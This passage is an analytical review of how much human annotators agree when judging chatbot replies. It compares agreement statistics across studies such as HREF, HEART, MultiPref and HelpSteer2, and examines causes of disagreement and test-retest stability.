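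Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. That is plausible, but on contested items the judge is also scored against an answer that fewer people chose. If only two of five people chose that answer, a judge that behaved exactly like a typical annotator would usually miss it too.

The appendix supports this second reading. It reports how strongly automatic scores correlated with human scores at each level of agreement. From data with a plurality to data with full agreement, the yes-or-no judge's correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.83 for content and from 0.41 to 0.54 for style. The correlation for ROUGE-L, a formula that measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, also rose, from 0.56 to 0.68 for content and from 0.49 to 0.65 for style. ROUGE-L involves no interpretation, so its improvement must come from the labels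 and the mix of items. Unanimous items probably include many extreme cases, where the two lines are almost identical or have nothing in common.

### Agreement by subject

Lyu and colleagues measured 67.0% leave-one-out agreement for HREF, averaged over 11 kinds of request, with four votes per comparison. Annotators could also call a tie, and did so 4.9% of the time.

| Kind of request | Example | Annotators | Random choice |
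|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over numerical data | How much did sales rise from January to February? | 74.3% | 50.0% |
| Extraction | List the sizes of tick mentioned in a text | 73.8% | 47.7% |
| Closed question answering | Answer a question from a supplied passage | 71.9% | 41.1% |
| Fact checking | Name the most cited AI papers of 2022 | 71.0% | 45.3% |
| Rewriting | Put a sentence into the active voice | 69.9% | 47.3% |
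| Classification | Is a poem's title childish or mature? | 69.8% | 50.0% |
| Generation | Write a poem about tacos | 66.3% | 54.9% |
| Summarization | Reduce a passage to one sentence | 63.4% | 50.1% |
| Multi-document synthesis | Judge a restaurant from several reviews | 62.8% | 44.8% |
| Brainstorming | What to look for when buying a car | 62.6% | 46.3% |
| Open question answering | Do tomatoes contain MSG? | 59.5% | 49.5% |

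Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily a reader can verify the answer, and most of the table fits that explanation. Annotators agreed most when the request had a checkable result, and less on brainstorming and summaries, where replies can differ in content, detail and tone at once.

Open questions are the exception, since the example has a factual answer but annotators agreed least on this category. Perhaps both replies were often correct, so people chose on other grounds, such as length. A rule that always picked the shorter reply matched the human votes on open questions 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators matched one another.

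The last column shows roughly how precise the figures are. Choosing at random should score just under 50% in every category, but the measured values run from 41.1% to 54.9%. With an average of about 160 comparisons per category, gaps of a few points may be noise. The gap of about 15 points between the top and bottom rows is less likely to be noise.

Emotional support resembles the open-ended categories because no one can look up the right way to comfort someone. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the healthcare company Hippocratic AI and three universities, still reports 79.5% agreement between people. Raters read a conversation with someone in distress and chose which of two final messages continued it more naturally and empathically. Five people from a pool of 15 judged each pair, without a list of criteria.

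The paper doesn't say how it calculated the 79.5%, and it describes the choice as forced but reports 17.4% ties in comparisons between human and model replies. Raters probably could call a tie, and the 79.5% is probably pairwise agreement, because those assumptions fit the paper's other agreement statistic, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.673. If 17.4% of all answers were ties and the rest were evenly divided between the two positions, chance agreement would be 0.37, and pairwise agreement of 79.5% would correspond to a kappa of 0.67. With only two possible answers, kappa would be 0.59.

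*HEART* also reports that LLM judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time across 1,125 comparisons, and describes this as closely matching the human figure. However, its methods section defines human-model agreement as a match between the judges' majority choice and the people's majority choice. Two majorities should match more often than two individuals. If the paper followed that definition, the models agreed less closely with people than the similar percentages suggest.

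Human-model agreement fell to 61.3% on ambiguous pairs, which were those where the five people had no clear consensus and the model judges' rankings were also mixed. Some of the fall follows from that definition, because when both groups are split, either group's majority could easily have gone the other way.

In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori (2026) found no agreement beyond chance between two licensed psychologists, who compared conversations that two emotional-support chatbots had held in Mexican Spanish with a simulated user. On the 17 comparisons for which the paper reports their agreement, they agreed on 8 (47%), with a Gwet's AC1 of −0.04. The paper doesn't list the possible answers, but the coefficient implies that there were two. With three, the chance agreement used in AC1 would be at most one third, and 47% agreement would give a value of at least 0.2.

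With only 17 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval around the psychologists' 47% agreement runs from about 26% to 69%, and Chacón Sartori calls the result preliminary. The paper treats this agreement as the ceiling for an LLM judge, which agreed with one psychologist on 76% of 21 comparisons and with the other on 60% of 15. Exceeding 47% is weak evidence of a judge's quality, because a judge can do so by choosing between responses at random.

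Raters for *HEART* compared single messages from humans and 16 models of very uneven quality, whereas the psychologists compared conversations from only two systems, which may have been about equally good. Because the tasks differed so much, the results don't establish that clinicians disagree more than lay people about emotional support.

### The question and the people answering it

Researchers can raise agreement by changing what they ask. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tested 13 wordings of questions about chatbots and kept those that produced the most agreement. Annotators saw two whole conversations side by side and chose one of the two speakers, with no tie option. For each of two conversation tasks, the team hand-picked a single pair in which one speaker was a human and the other a weak chatbot that tended to repeat itself. About 20 people answered each question, and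 the team measured agreement as the share who gave the more popular answer.

When annotators were asked to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was more interesting, 86.7% chose the same speaker. Only 69.6% did when asked which speaker was more boring. Agreement ranged from 71.4% to 76.9% on questions about which speaker sounded more human, and from 85% to 100% on questions about knowledge.

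Li and colleagues take this as evidence that wording matters a great deal, which is plausible, but their test was small. With 20 answers each, two equally good questions would differ by as much as 86.7% and 69.6% about one time in five by chance. If 20 people answered by flipping coins, on average about 59% of them would land on the more popular side, so the baseline for these scores is about 59%, not 50%. Keeping the best of several noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winner is.

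Li and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who choose questions for high agreement must still check that each question measures what they care about. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on which reply is longer, for example, but their answers would not measure quality.

In pilot studies for UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues asked annotators which of two lines was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to choose when both lines were reasonable. The team concluded that forcing the choice adds noise and lowers agreement, though they give no agreement figures for the pilots. They switched to asking whether a single line was reasonable, yes or no. Every model scored well above 80% of the maximum on this question, so it hardly separated them, and annotators could agree simply by answering yes. A developer who needs to rank two good chatbots still has to ask annotators to compare them.

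Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) collected judgments of the same four chatbots from four groups: 46 students who had just talked to the chatbots, eight students who only read the conversations, 32 crowd workers and three chatbot developers. All four groups answered each of eight questions, on matters such as grammar, consistency and overall quality, both by rating a conversation from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two conversations.

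Agreement between groups was low. Across six pairings of groups, eight questions and two formats, only six of the 96 values of Krippendorff's alpha exceeded 0.5. All six involved the developers, a group of just three people. Agreement also varied by question. When crowd workers and the students who only read the conversations chose between two conversations, alpha was 0.38 for overall quality and −0.04 for grammar.

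Most of the disagreement between crowd workers and the students who had talked to the chatbots was also present among the crowd workers themselves. When two crowd workers chose between the same conversations, their alpha averaged only 0.30 across the eight questions, compared with 0.10 between crowd workers and students. Low agreement between groups therefore doesn't mean that each group had a shared view that differed from the others'. The developers had an alpha of 1.00 among themselves on overall quality, but this comes from 11 comparisons.

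### One set of opinions, five different figures

Two studies could report very different figures even with the same people and the same replies. Suppose that on every item 80% of the pool prefers the same reply, there are no ties, and each position wins half the time. The statistics in these studies would then describe this identical behaviour as follows.

| Statistic | Value | Value if everyone flips a coin | Where it appears |
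|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 people choosing the more popular reply | 80% | 59% | Li and colleagues |
| One person matching the majority of three others | 74% | 50% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Pairwise agreement | 68% | 50% | Chacón Sartori and probably *HEART* |
| Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 | 0 | Subasic and colleagues; Finch and colleagues |
| All five people giving the same answer | 33% | 6% | Subasic and colleagues |

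An agreement figure of 80% in one paper and 0.36 in another are different statistics, so the gap between them doesn't show that the first group agreed far more. Converting everything to one statistic would fix this, but it usually requires the individual votes, and the studies would still differ in what people judged. Li and colleagues picked a pair with an obvious winner, while Lyu and colleagues sampled replies from 32 models and compared them all with the same strong one. These choices made a higher figure likely in the first study.

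### Does agreement fall as models become closer?

A common explanation for these differences is that people agree when one reply is plainly worse, and agree less as the competing models become more alike. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) tested this most directly in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, which compared ten chatbots on five sets of prompts. Usually three crowd workers judged each pair of replies, choosing A, B or a tie. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across the experiments. Unanimous votes were more common, and split votes less common, in comparisons where one chatbot won by a larger margin.

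This supports the explanation, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. Let p be the share of the pool that prefers model X's reply on one item, leaving ties aside. Two people then agree on that item with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging over all items gives:

pairwise agreement = 1 − 2w(1 − w) + 2v

Here w is X's overall win rate, and v is the variance of p, which measures how much people's preference for X varies from item to item. The variance can't be negative, so the win rate sets a minimum for agreement. If X wins 90% of the votes, agreement is at least 82%, because few votes go against X.

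When the models are evenly matched, agreement can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Suppose X always writes the better poem, Y always writes the better recipe, and the items are half poems and half recipes. If every annotator can see the difference, each model wins half the votes and agreement is perfect. If instead the two replies are equally good on every item, each model still wins half the votes, but agreement is 50%. A large gap between models guarantees high agreement, but agreement can also be high when the gap is small, because it depends on how close the replies are on each item.

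The same point applies to a check in which Li and colleagues compared conversations from the same chatbot. The votes split close to 50–50, as they should when neither side has an advantage. This doesn't show that annotators disagreed about these conversations, because at most one person judged each pair. The same chatbot can have good and bad conversations, so a second person might have made the same choice.

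How close two models appear also depends on what people see. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared a chatbot with and without further training on dialogue. People who chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn picked the further-trained model as sounding more human 84% of the time, excluding the first turn. When people compared whole conversations, they picked it only 54% of the time. By the formula, these win rates imply agreement of at least 73% and at least 50%, respectively.

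The order was reversed for another pair of models, a chatbot with and without a rule that made its replies longer. People preferred the version with longer replies 67% of the time when choosing turn by turn and 77% when comparing whole conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length is more obvious across two full conversations, while a reply that makes little sense is more obvious to someone still talking to the chatbot. The measured difference between two models can therefore be large or small depending on the procedure.

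UPHELD is more helpful at the level of single items because it includes two kinds of line with an obvious answer. One was a random line, usually unrelated to the conversation, and the other was a rewording of the writer's own line. Subasic and colleagues found the highest agreement on these two. Annotators needed a question with a clear answer in order to agree, but they did not need a plainly worse reply, since the rewording was not a bad one.

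Agreement was about the same for all the other models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. If better models automatically led to less agreement, it should have been lower for the newer ones. But the annotators compared each model's line with a human writer's. They never compared GPT-5 with another strong model, where the explanation predicts the most disagreement.

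## What do low-agreement items have in common?

A split vote can come from a near-tie, where the two replies are so close in quality that annotators choose almost at random, or from a conflict, where each annotator sees a clear difference but they disagree about which reply is better. Zhang and colleagues looked for conflicts in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by searching for items where annotators voted firmly for opposite replies. They then read a sample to work out why the annotators disagreed.

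### Conflicts between firm preferences

An item has *diverging preferences* if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was stronger than slight. The necklace item qualifies because one annotator found reply A much better and another preferred B.

Diverging preferences therefore differ from low agreement. Three votes for "A slightly better" and one for "B much better" count as diverging preferences, even though A has a clear majority. An even split of two votes for "A slightly better" and two for "B slightly better" does not count. The rule excludes many near-ties, but also every mild disagreement.

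By this definition, annotators diverged on 39% of the items in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They often held strong preferences on both sides. Among the items that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, 178 from MultiPref had diverging preferences, and on 74 of these, each reply had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. The same was true of 69 of the 147 from HelpSteer2. People have little reason to express a strong preference between two nearly equal replies, so near-ties probably don't explain these items. Carelessness still could, because careless annotators can also choose "much better".

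The gap between 39% and 24% could exist even if NVIDIA's annotators were no more like-minded. Every MultiPref item has four votes, while most HelpSteer2 items have three, and an extra vote makes disagreement more likely. If 80% of the pool prefers the same reply, a group of three will include votes for both replies 48% of the time, and a group of four 59% of the time. Deriving HelpSteer2's preferences from separate scores also turns some slight preferences into ties.

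The prompts differ as well. MultiPref includes prompts from the part of an Anthropic dataset that deals with harmful requests. More than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and Wang, Dong and colleagues told annotators to flag unsafe content. HelpSteer2 therefore has few items where people could disagree about whether a chatbot should help.

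### Ten possible causes

Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement by reading 100 randomly chosen diverging items from each dataset. The causes fall into four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. An item can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Class | Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
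| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Is a gold or a silver necklace the better gift? |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% | Compare the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Write a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Explain Schrödinger's cat |
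| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | What are acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet? |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Solve a sum written in garbled letters and digits |
| Refusals | One reply complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% | Design a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Refusals | Both replies refuse | 20% | 0% | Why are Latinos privileged? |
| Errors | False or defective content | 14% | 24% | Find a generator of a group of integers |

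A user asked a language model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. In one reply, the server introduced itself as robust and scalable. The other reply showed only the prompt where a user would type a command. Someone who wanted to practise database commands would need the second reply, while someone who expected a role-play might prefer the first. The user didn't say which they wanted, and annotators can't ask. More votes would show how most people read the request, but not what this user meant.

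The disagreement on the hot pot item is a matter of style. One reply compared the two cities feature by feature (spiciness, broth, dipping sauces), and the other gave each city its own heading. Readers who want to know how the broths differ can find the answer faster in the first, while readers who want to know what Chengdu hot pot is like may prefer the second. People could disagree about which reply is better even if both contained the same facts.

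On the video game item, one reply apologized and declined, while the other called the question fascinating and began to discuss the politics, sociology and psychology such a game would involve. Annotators who read the replies the same way could still disagree about how a chatbot should respond. Someone who saw the request as ordinary fiction would find the refusal useless, whereas someone worried about real violence might approve of it.

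Conflicts between two refusals were more common in MultiPref. On the question about Latinos, one reply said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologized and rejected the premise.

The four kinds of refusal overlap because safety and capabilities are reasons for refusing, while the other two rows describe how the replies compare. Items with at least one refusal, the sum of those other two rows, make up about 25% of the diverging preferences in MultiPref (10 of the 39 percentage points) and 4% in HelpSteer2 (about 1 of the 24 points). If the samples are representative, the choice of prompts could account for more than half of the gap between the datasets.

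### Does a difference in style explain the disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators reflect individual preferences rather than annotation mistakes. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and differing interpretations of the prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. Their conclusion challenges the common practice of treating dissenting votes as noise when training a reward model on majority labels.

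The evidence comes from the researchers' own reading. To test the list, three of them independently assigned causes to 50 new items from each dataset. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is reasonable agreement on a hard task, but people who had not worked on the list might agree less. The causes are also hard to separate. For example, the longer necklace reply is a numbered list, so a reader could attribute the conflict to verbosity, format or both.

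The samples were small. If the 38% for verbosity comes from 100 items, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 48%, and with 50 items it would run from about 26% to 52%. The difference between 38% and 44% could easily be due to chance. The difference for format (20% against 32%) is weak evidence at best, but the absence of safety conflicts from HelpSteer2 is probably not due to chance.

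The study also lacks a comparison group. Zhang and colleagues read only items on which annotators diverged, and any two chatbot replies are likely to differ in length or layout. If a reader would also notice a marked difference in length on 40% of the items where annotators agreed, the figures of 38% and 44% would not be evidence that length causes disagreement. A stronger test would mix diverging and unanimous items and have readers record the differences without knowing how annotators had voted.

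Two replies may differ in a real way without that difference having affected the annotators' judgments. In HelpSteer2's published scores, verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. Length may have hardly mattered, or some annotators may have liked long replies while others disliked them, so that their preferences cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues' explanation requires such opposed tastes, but an average across annotators can't confirm that they exist.

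*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) looked more directly for opposed tastes in stories. Annotators compared stories from models that reason before answering with stories from models that don't. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.07, barely above chance. One annotator favoured the reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most qualities, while another chose them 36.7% of the time overall. The paper also compared each annotator's judgments of particular qualities with their overall choices. It attributes the disagreement to the different weights annotators gave to qualities such as clarity and emotional immediacy.

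That is plausible, but annotators may form an overall impression first and then judge each quality to match. The individual preferences may also be partly due to chance. A figure of 36.7% would match 11 choices out of 30, and 30 coin flips give 11 or fewer heads about one time in ten.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker et al., 2025) blurred the text of 1,000 items from Anthropic's helpfulness data and recorded what annotators revealed with the mouse while deciding. Three crowd workers judged each item, and alpha was 0.25. After each choice, the annotator picked a reason, such as "more helpful", "more accurate" or "more concise". The link between these reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

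Reading behaviour was more clearly connected to disagreement. Annotators who went back and forth between the replies were more likely to disagree with others, and disagreeing pairs read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315 for agreeing pairs). This suggests that some disagreement comes from hesitation rather than firm, opposed tastes. However, the differences are small, and having to uncover the text with a mouse may change how people read. De Langis and colleagues also included mild disagreements, which Zhang and colleagues had screened out.

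### Errors that annotators miss

Annotators can disagree especially firmly about replies that contain errors. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in HelpSteer2's published scores, so an annotator who notices a mistake will probably mark the reply down sharply, while another who misses it may prefer that reply.

In one example, the user asked for an efficient way to find a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a certain group of integers. One reply recommended Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither method finds a generator by itself. An annotator who doesn't know number theory has to choose on other grounds, such as which explanation sounds clearer.

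*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is an early study of annotators' mistakes. Crowd workers marked whether replies contained various kinds of error, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each kind themselves. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors and fewer misrepresentations of the request than the researchers did. They missed more of both when the researchers had told the model to write assertively. Crowd workers also agreed less about factual errors (Gwet's AC1 of 0.64) than about whether a reply was a refusal (0.94), which is easy to see.

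The models in that experiment are long outdated, but confident claims are hard to check whichever model makes them. Some annotators also don't read far enough to find a mistake. de Langis and colleagues found that people often skipped the ends of replies, especially of the reply they later rejected. But skipping did not predict disagreement, since annotators who agreed read 58% of the words on average and those who disagreed read 57%. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA encouraged annotators to search the internet when judging replies, which should help with facts they don't know.

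A missed error doesn't always produce a split vote. Suppose one reply contains an error that each of four annotators has a 10% chance of noticing. Anyone who notices it votes against that reply, and everyone else votes for it. All four will miss the error 66% of the time and unanimously choose the faulty reply. If the chance of noticing is 50%, the vote will split 88% of the time. Disagreement is therefore most likely when some annotators notice an error and others don't. The figures of 14% and 24% in the table cover only diverging items, so they don't show how often everyone missed an error, and the researchers may have missed some errors too.

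### Disagreement with a committee of reward models

Most preference datasets have only one vote per item, so researchers have looked for substitutes for a second annotator. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight reward models that had scored well on a public test. For each item in Anthropic's dataset, they counted how many of the eight gave a higher score to the reply the original annotator chose.

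All eight agreed with the annotator's label on 37% of the items, four to seven agreed on another 37%, one to three on 19%, and none on 7%. Yeh and colleagues treat the last two groups, just over a quarter of the data, as a sign of serious quality problems.

Disagreement between models and the original label doesn't measure disagreement between people. On one item, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The original annotator chose a reply suggesting that the user talk with the dog and let it say what it needs, over one that recommended a bed and toys. All eight models preferred the bed and toys, and four people probably would too. The item has a clear answer, and the original label looks like one person's slip or joke.

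Reward models can agree on an item that divides people. They may share a bias because they were trained on similar data. They also have to give one reply the higher score, even when both are bad.

In a follow-up, Yeh and colleagues sampled 40 items from each of the four groups and had three new annotators judge them, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. They then looked for causes in three sets of items: items where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the original label, items where most of the new annotators called both replies bad, and items where the new annotators disagreed with one another.

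| Cause | Everyone rejects the label | Both replies are bad | The three people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective request | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good reply | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both replies | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both replies | 9% | 36% | 4% |

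The 64% is high partly because the researchers considered only labels that most of the new annotators had already rejected, as one would expect them to do with a mistaken label. Still, it is far higher than 2%. If a developer used the committee to find contested items, most of the items that all eight models rejected would be mislabelled instead.

The right-hand column partly supports Zhang and colleagues. A subjective request might ask for travel recommendations, with one reply suggesting shopping and the other a zoo. People with different criteria might disagree about whether a chatbot should answer at once or ask a question first. But the most common cause, different thresholds, is not on their list. In these cases, annotators saw the same strengths and weaknesses, but one thought both replies were bad while another still preferred one of them. Such votes don't favour opposite replies,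 so the rule for diverging preferences would usually exclude them.

### The same items under two questions

All these explanations attribute disagreement to the item. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked whether annotators would still disagree on the same items if the question changed. They used 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The annotators were 33 computer science graduate students, who received an hour of training but deliberately general instructions about what made a reply good.

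Two students judged each item twice, on different occasions and in a different order. In one task they rated a single reply from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both replies, chose A, B or neither, and said whether the better one was a little or much better. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived a preference from the single ratings by comparing the scores each student gave the two replies.

| Agreement between the two students | Rating one reply | Comparing two replies |
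|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa of the scores | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one student had none | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa of the preferences | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Judgments at least three points apart | 9.8% | 13% |

Overall agreement was similar, so the experiment did not support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. However, the students mostly disagreed on different items in the two tasks. The sizes of their disagreements on an item in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two judgments were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical sets). Two unrelated sets containing 9.8% and 13% of the items would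 have an overlap of about 0.11.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every task, and that difficulty depends more on the design of the experiment than on the item. In one of their examples, a user insists on stealing a car. One reply says theft is illegal and dangerous and suggests Uber or Lyft, while the other says the law exists for a reason. Two students might each give both refusals a 4, then disagree when asked whether practical advice is better than a moral point. The ambiguity would then come from the combination of the item, the question and the people answering it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotation research, likewise divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they can interact.

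Evidence from another kind of task suggests that the item still matters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, language models were much less likely to match one person's label for a text if two other people had disagreed about it. Texts that divided two people were also hard for new judges, at least when everyone applied the same written definitions. Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no such connection for preferences. The items that divided pairs of language models overlapped by less than 0.07 with the items that divided people. But these were small models, and the researchers inferred their preferences from how well each model predicted the two replies, so the result may not apply to the LLM judges developers use today.

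### Why the correlation would be low anyway

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different kinds of disagreement. Suppose a generous student gives two replies a 5 and a 4, and a strict student gives them a 2 and a 1. Their ratings are three points apart on each reply, so the ratings look ambiguous, yet both students prefer the first reply. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared gaps in ratings with gaps in preferences, and the two kinds of gap would differ even if nobody changed their mind.

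Two votes are also a noisy measure of how contested an item is. Even if the pool is evenly divided, two people will agree half the time. Suppose that the share of the pool preferring A is the same under both questions and that every share from 0 to 1 is equally common across items. If a different pair of people answered each question, the correlation between disagreement on one question and disagreement on the other would be only 0.10, even though each item is equally contested under both.

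Dsouza and Kovatchev used the same two students for both tasks, so a change of annotators can't have affected the results. If the students' preferences had been perfectly stable and the question had made no difference, they would have disagreed about the same items each time. But even modest instability would sharply lower the correlation between their disagreements on the two tasks. Suppose two people have fixed opinions that match on 90% of items, but each vote has a 15% chance of contradicting the voter's opinion. They will agree with each other about 70% of the time (a kappa of 0.4) and with their own earlier answers about 75% of the time (a kappa of 0.5), but the correlation between their disagreements on the two occasions will be only about 0.1.

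Those kappas are close to the ones in the experiment. A student's direct preference and the preference derived from the same student's ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.50. The two were identical 60% of the time, barely more often than two different students agreed within one task. The correlation of 0.2 could therefore arise because changing the question changes which items are ambiguous, or because students' answers would have varied even if the question had stayed the same. Separating these explanations requires asking the same people the same question twice.

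## Can real ambiguity be told apart from careless or unstable answers?

Two large pools of annotators can split about evenly between replies A and B for different reasons. In one pool, everyone flips a coin. In the other, half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B. Two randomly chosen annotators agree half the time in both pools, so one round of votes can't distinguish them, however many people vote. Asking the same annotators again makes it possible to measure test-retest agreement, which is how often the same annotator gives the same answer to the same item at a later time. It is 50% in the coin-flipping pool and 100% in the divided one.

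In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this result. Unless everyone votes the same way, anonymous choices between two replies could come from many mixtures of wavering, lasting disagreement and lack of preference. Their analysis includes a third pool, in which nobody prefers either reply but the form forces a choice.

| Pool | Votes for A | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier vote | Ties, if the form allows them |
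|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, leaning to A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question identifies the divided pool, and offering a tie identifies the pool without preferences. Telling all three apart takes both.

In real annotator pools, some disagreement comes from lasting differences between people and some from individuals answering inconsistently. Saravanan and colleagues derive a simple rule for separating the two. The share due to lasting differences is the rate at which two people disagree on an item minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If two annotators disagree 35% of the time and a single annotator changes their answer 25% of the time, lasting differences account for 10 of the 35 percentage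 points. The rule also holds for averages over a dataset. Developers would normally use it that way, because an estimate for a single item would require many people to answer it twice.

Few datasets contain the necessary repeats. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that even a platform with many comparisons may find it hard to get repeated ones from any single user. The calculations in both papers also assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, given that person's tendencies. Memory can break this assumption. If 40% of the coin-flippers remembered and repeated their first answer, test-retest agreement would rise from 50% to 70% without anyone having a preference.

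### What a repeat or a tie can reveal

The causes of disagreement from the previous section leave different traces when people vote again or can decline to choose.

| Cause of the split | The same person votes again | The form offers a tie or "can't judge" |
|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | The answer often changes | Many people use it |
| Differing tastes | The answer mostly stays the same | Few people use it |
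| Differing readings of the prompt or the criterion | The answer stays the same as long as the reading does | Few people use it |
| Inattention | The answer often changes, unless the person follows a habit | Use is haphazard |
| No opinion | The answer often changes | Many people use it |

Differences in taste and differences in how annotators interpret the request look alike in both columns. To separate them, a developer can clarify the task and check whether annotators still disagree. In the PostgreSQL example, the developer could tell annotators that the user wants to practise database commands. If nearly everyone then chose the bare command prompt, the original votes probably differed because annotators had interpreted the request differently.

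An annotator's lack of opinion also looks like a near-tie between the replies, even though the replies may differ in quality. Someone who knows no number theory may have no view on two explanations of a group generator, although a mathematician would see a clear difference.

Inattention is the hardest to recognise, because a careless annotator may still be consistent. A person who always picks the longer reply without reading it will have perfect test-retest agreement.

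The human study in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) illustrates the value of a tie option. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers from six models. After the researchers left out one annotator, Krippendorff's alpha among the other five was a moderate 0.47. In 63% of their disagreements, one person had called a tie and another had chosen a side. When both chose a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Without a tie option, the researchers could not have seen that these five people disagreed mostly about whether one answer was better, and much less about which one.

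### The same comparison three days later

There is little evidence on whether people's preferences between chatbot replies are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one small test, part of a study of whether people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and took prompts from each person's ChatGPT history. For each prompt, a model wrote one reply using the person's stored memories and another without them. The participant rated the pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

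Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68.0%.

| First answer | Same reply preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Someone who chooses one reply 80% of the time and the other 20%, independently on each occasion, would repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The overall figure is therefore what we would expect if people had a real but unsteady preference on every pair. By the same calculation, the figures for "much better" and "slightly better" correspond to splits of about 85/15 and 71/29.

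The answers were unstable even though the conditions favoured stability. Participants judged replies to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what another user wanted. The researchers had also used a language model to select the 15 pairs per person, out of 100, with the most substantial differences due to memory. Pairs chosen without this screening would probably include more near-ties.

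However, someone who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a mismatch, even though they hadn't switched to the opposite reply. In the study's main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If the second round had the same share of ties, only 14% of the repeated judgments would have switched to the opposite reply.

The sample is also very small. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 77% for the overall rate, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is in the expected direction, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in six even if preference strength made no difference. The subtraction rule cannot be applied here because each participant judged their own prompts, so no second person voted on the same items.

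The 68% could also arise if people have a completely firm preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 64%, because they would then repeat their choice on 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of all pairs. A third judgment of each pair wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict three identical answers 52% of the time. A fourth would, but the predicted rates of four identical answers are so close (41% under the earlier explanation and 44% under this one) that telling them apart would take a large sample.

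This matters when researchers treat an agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model can reach. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% test-retest figure. However, if people pick the reply they usually prefer 85% of the time, a model that always predicted that reply would be right about 85% of the time. The limit is 73.9% only if every preference is either completely firm or completely random.

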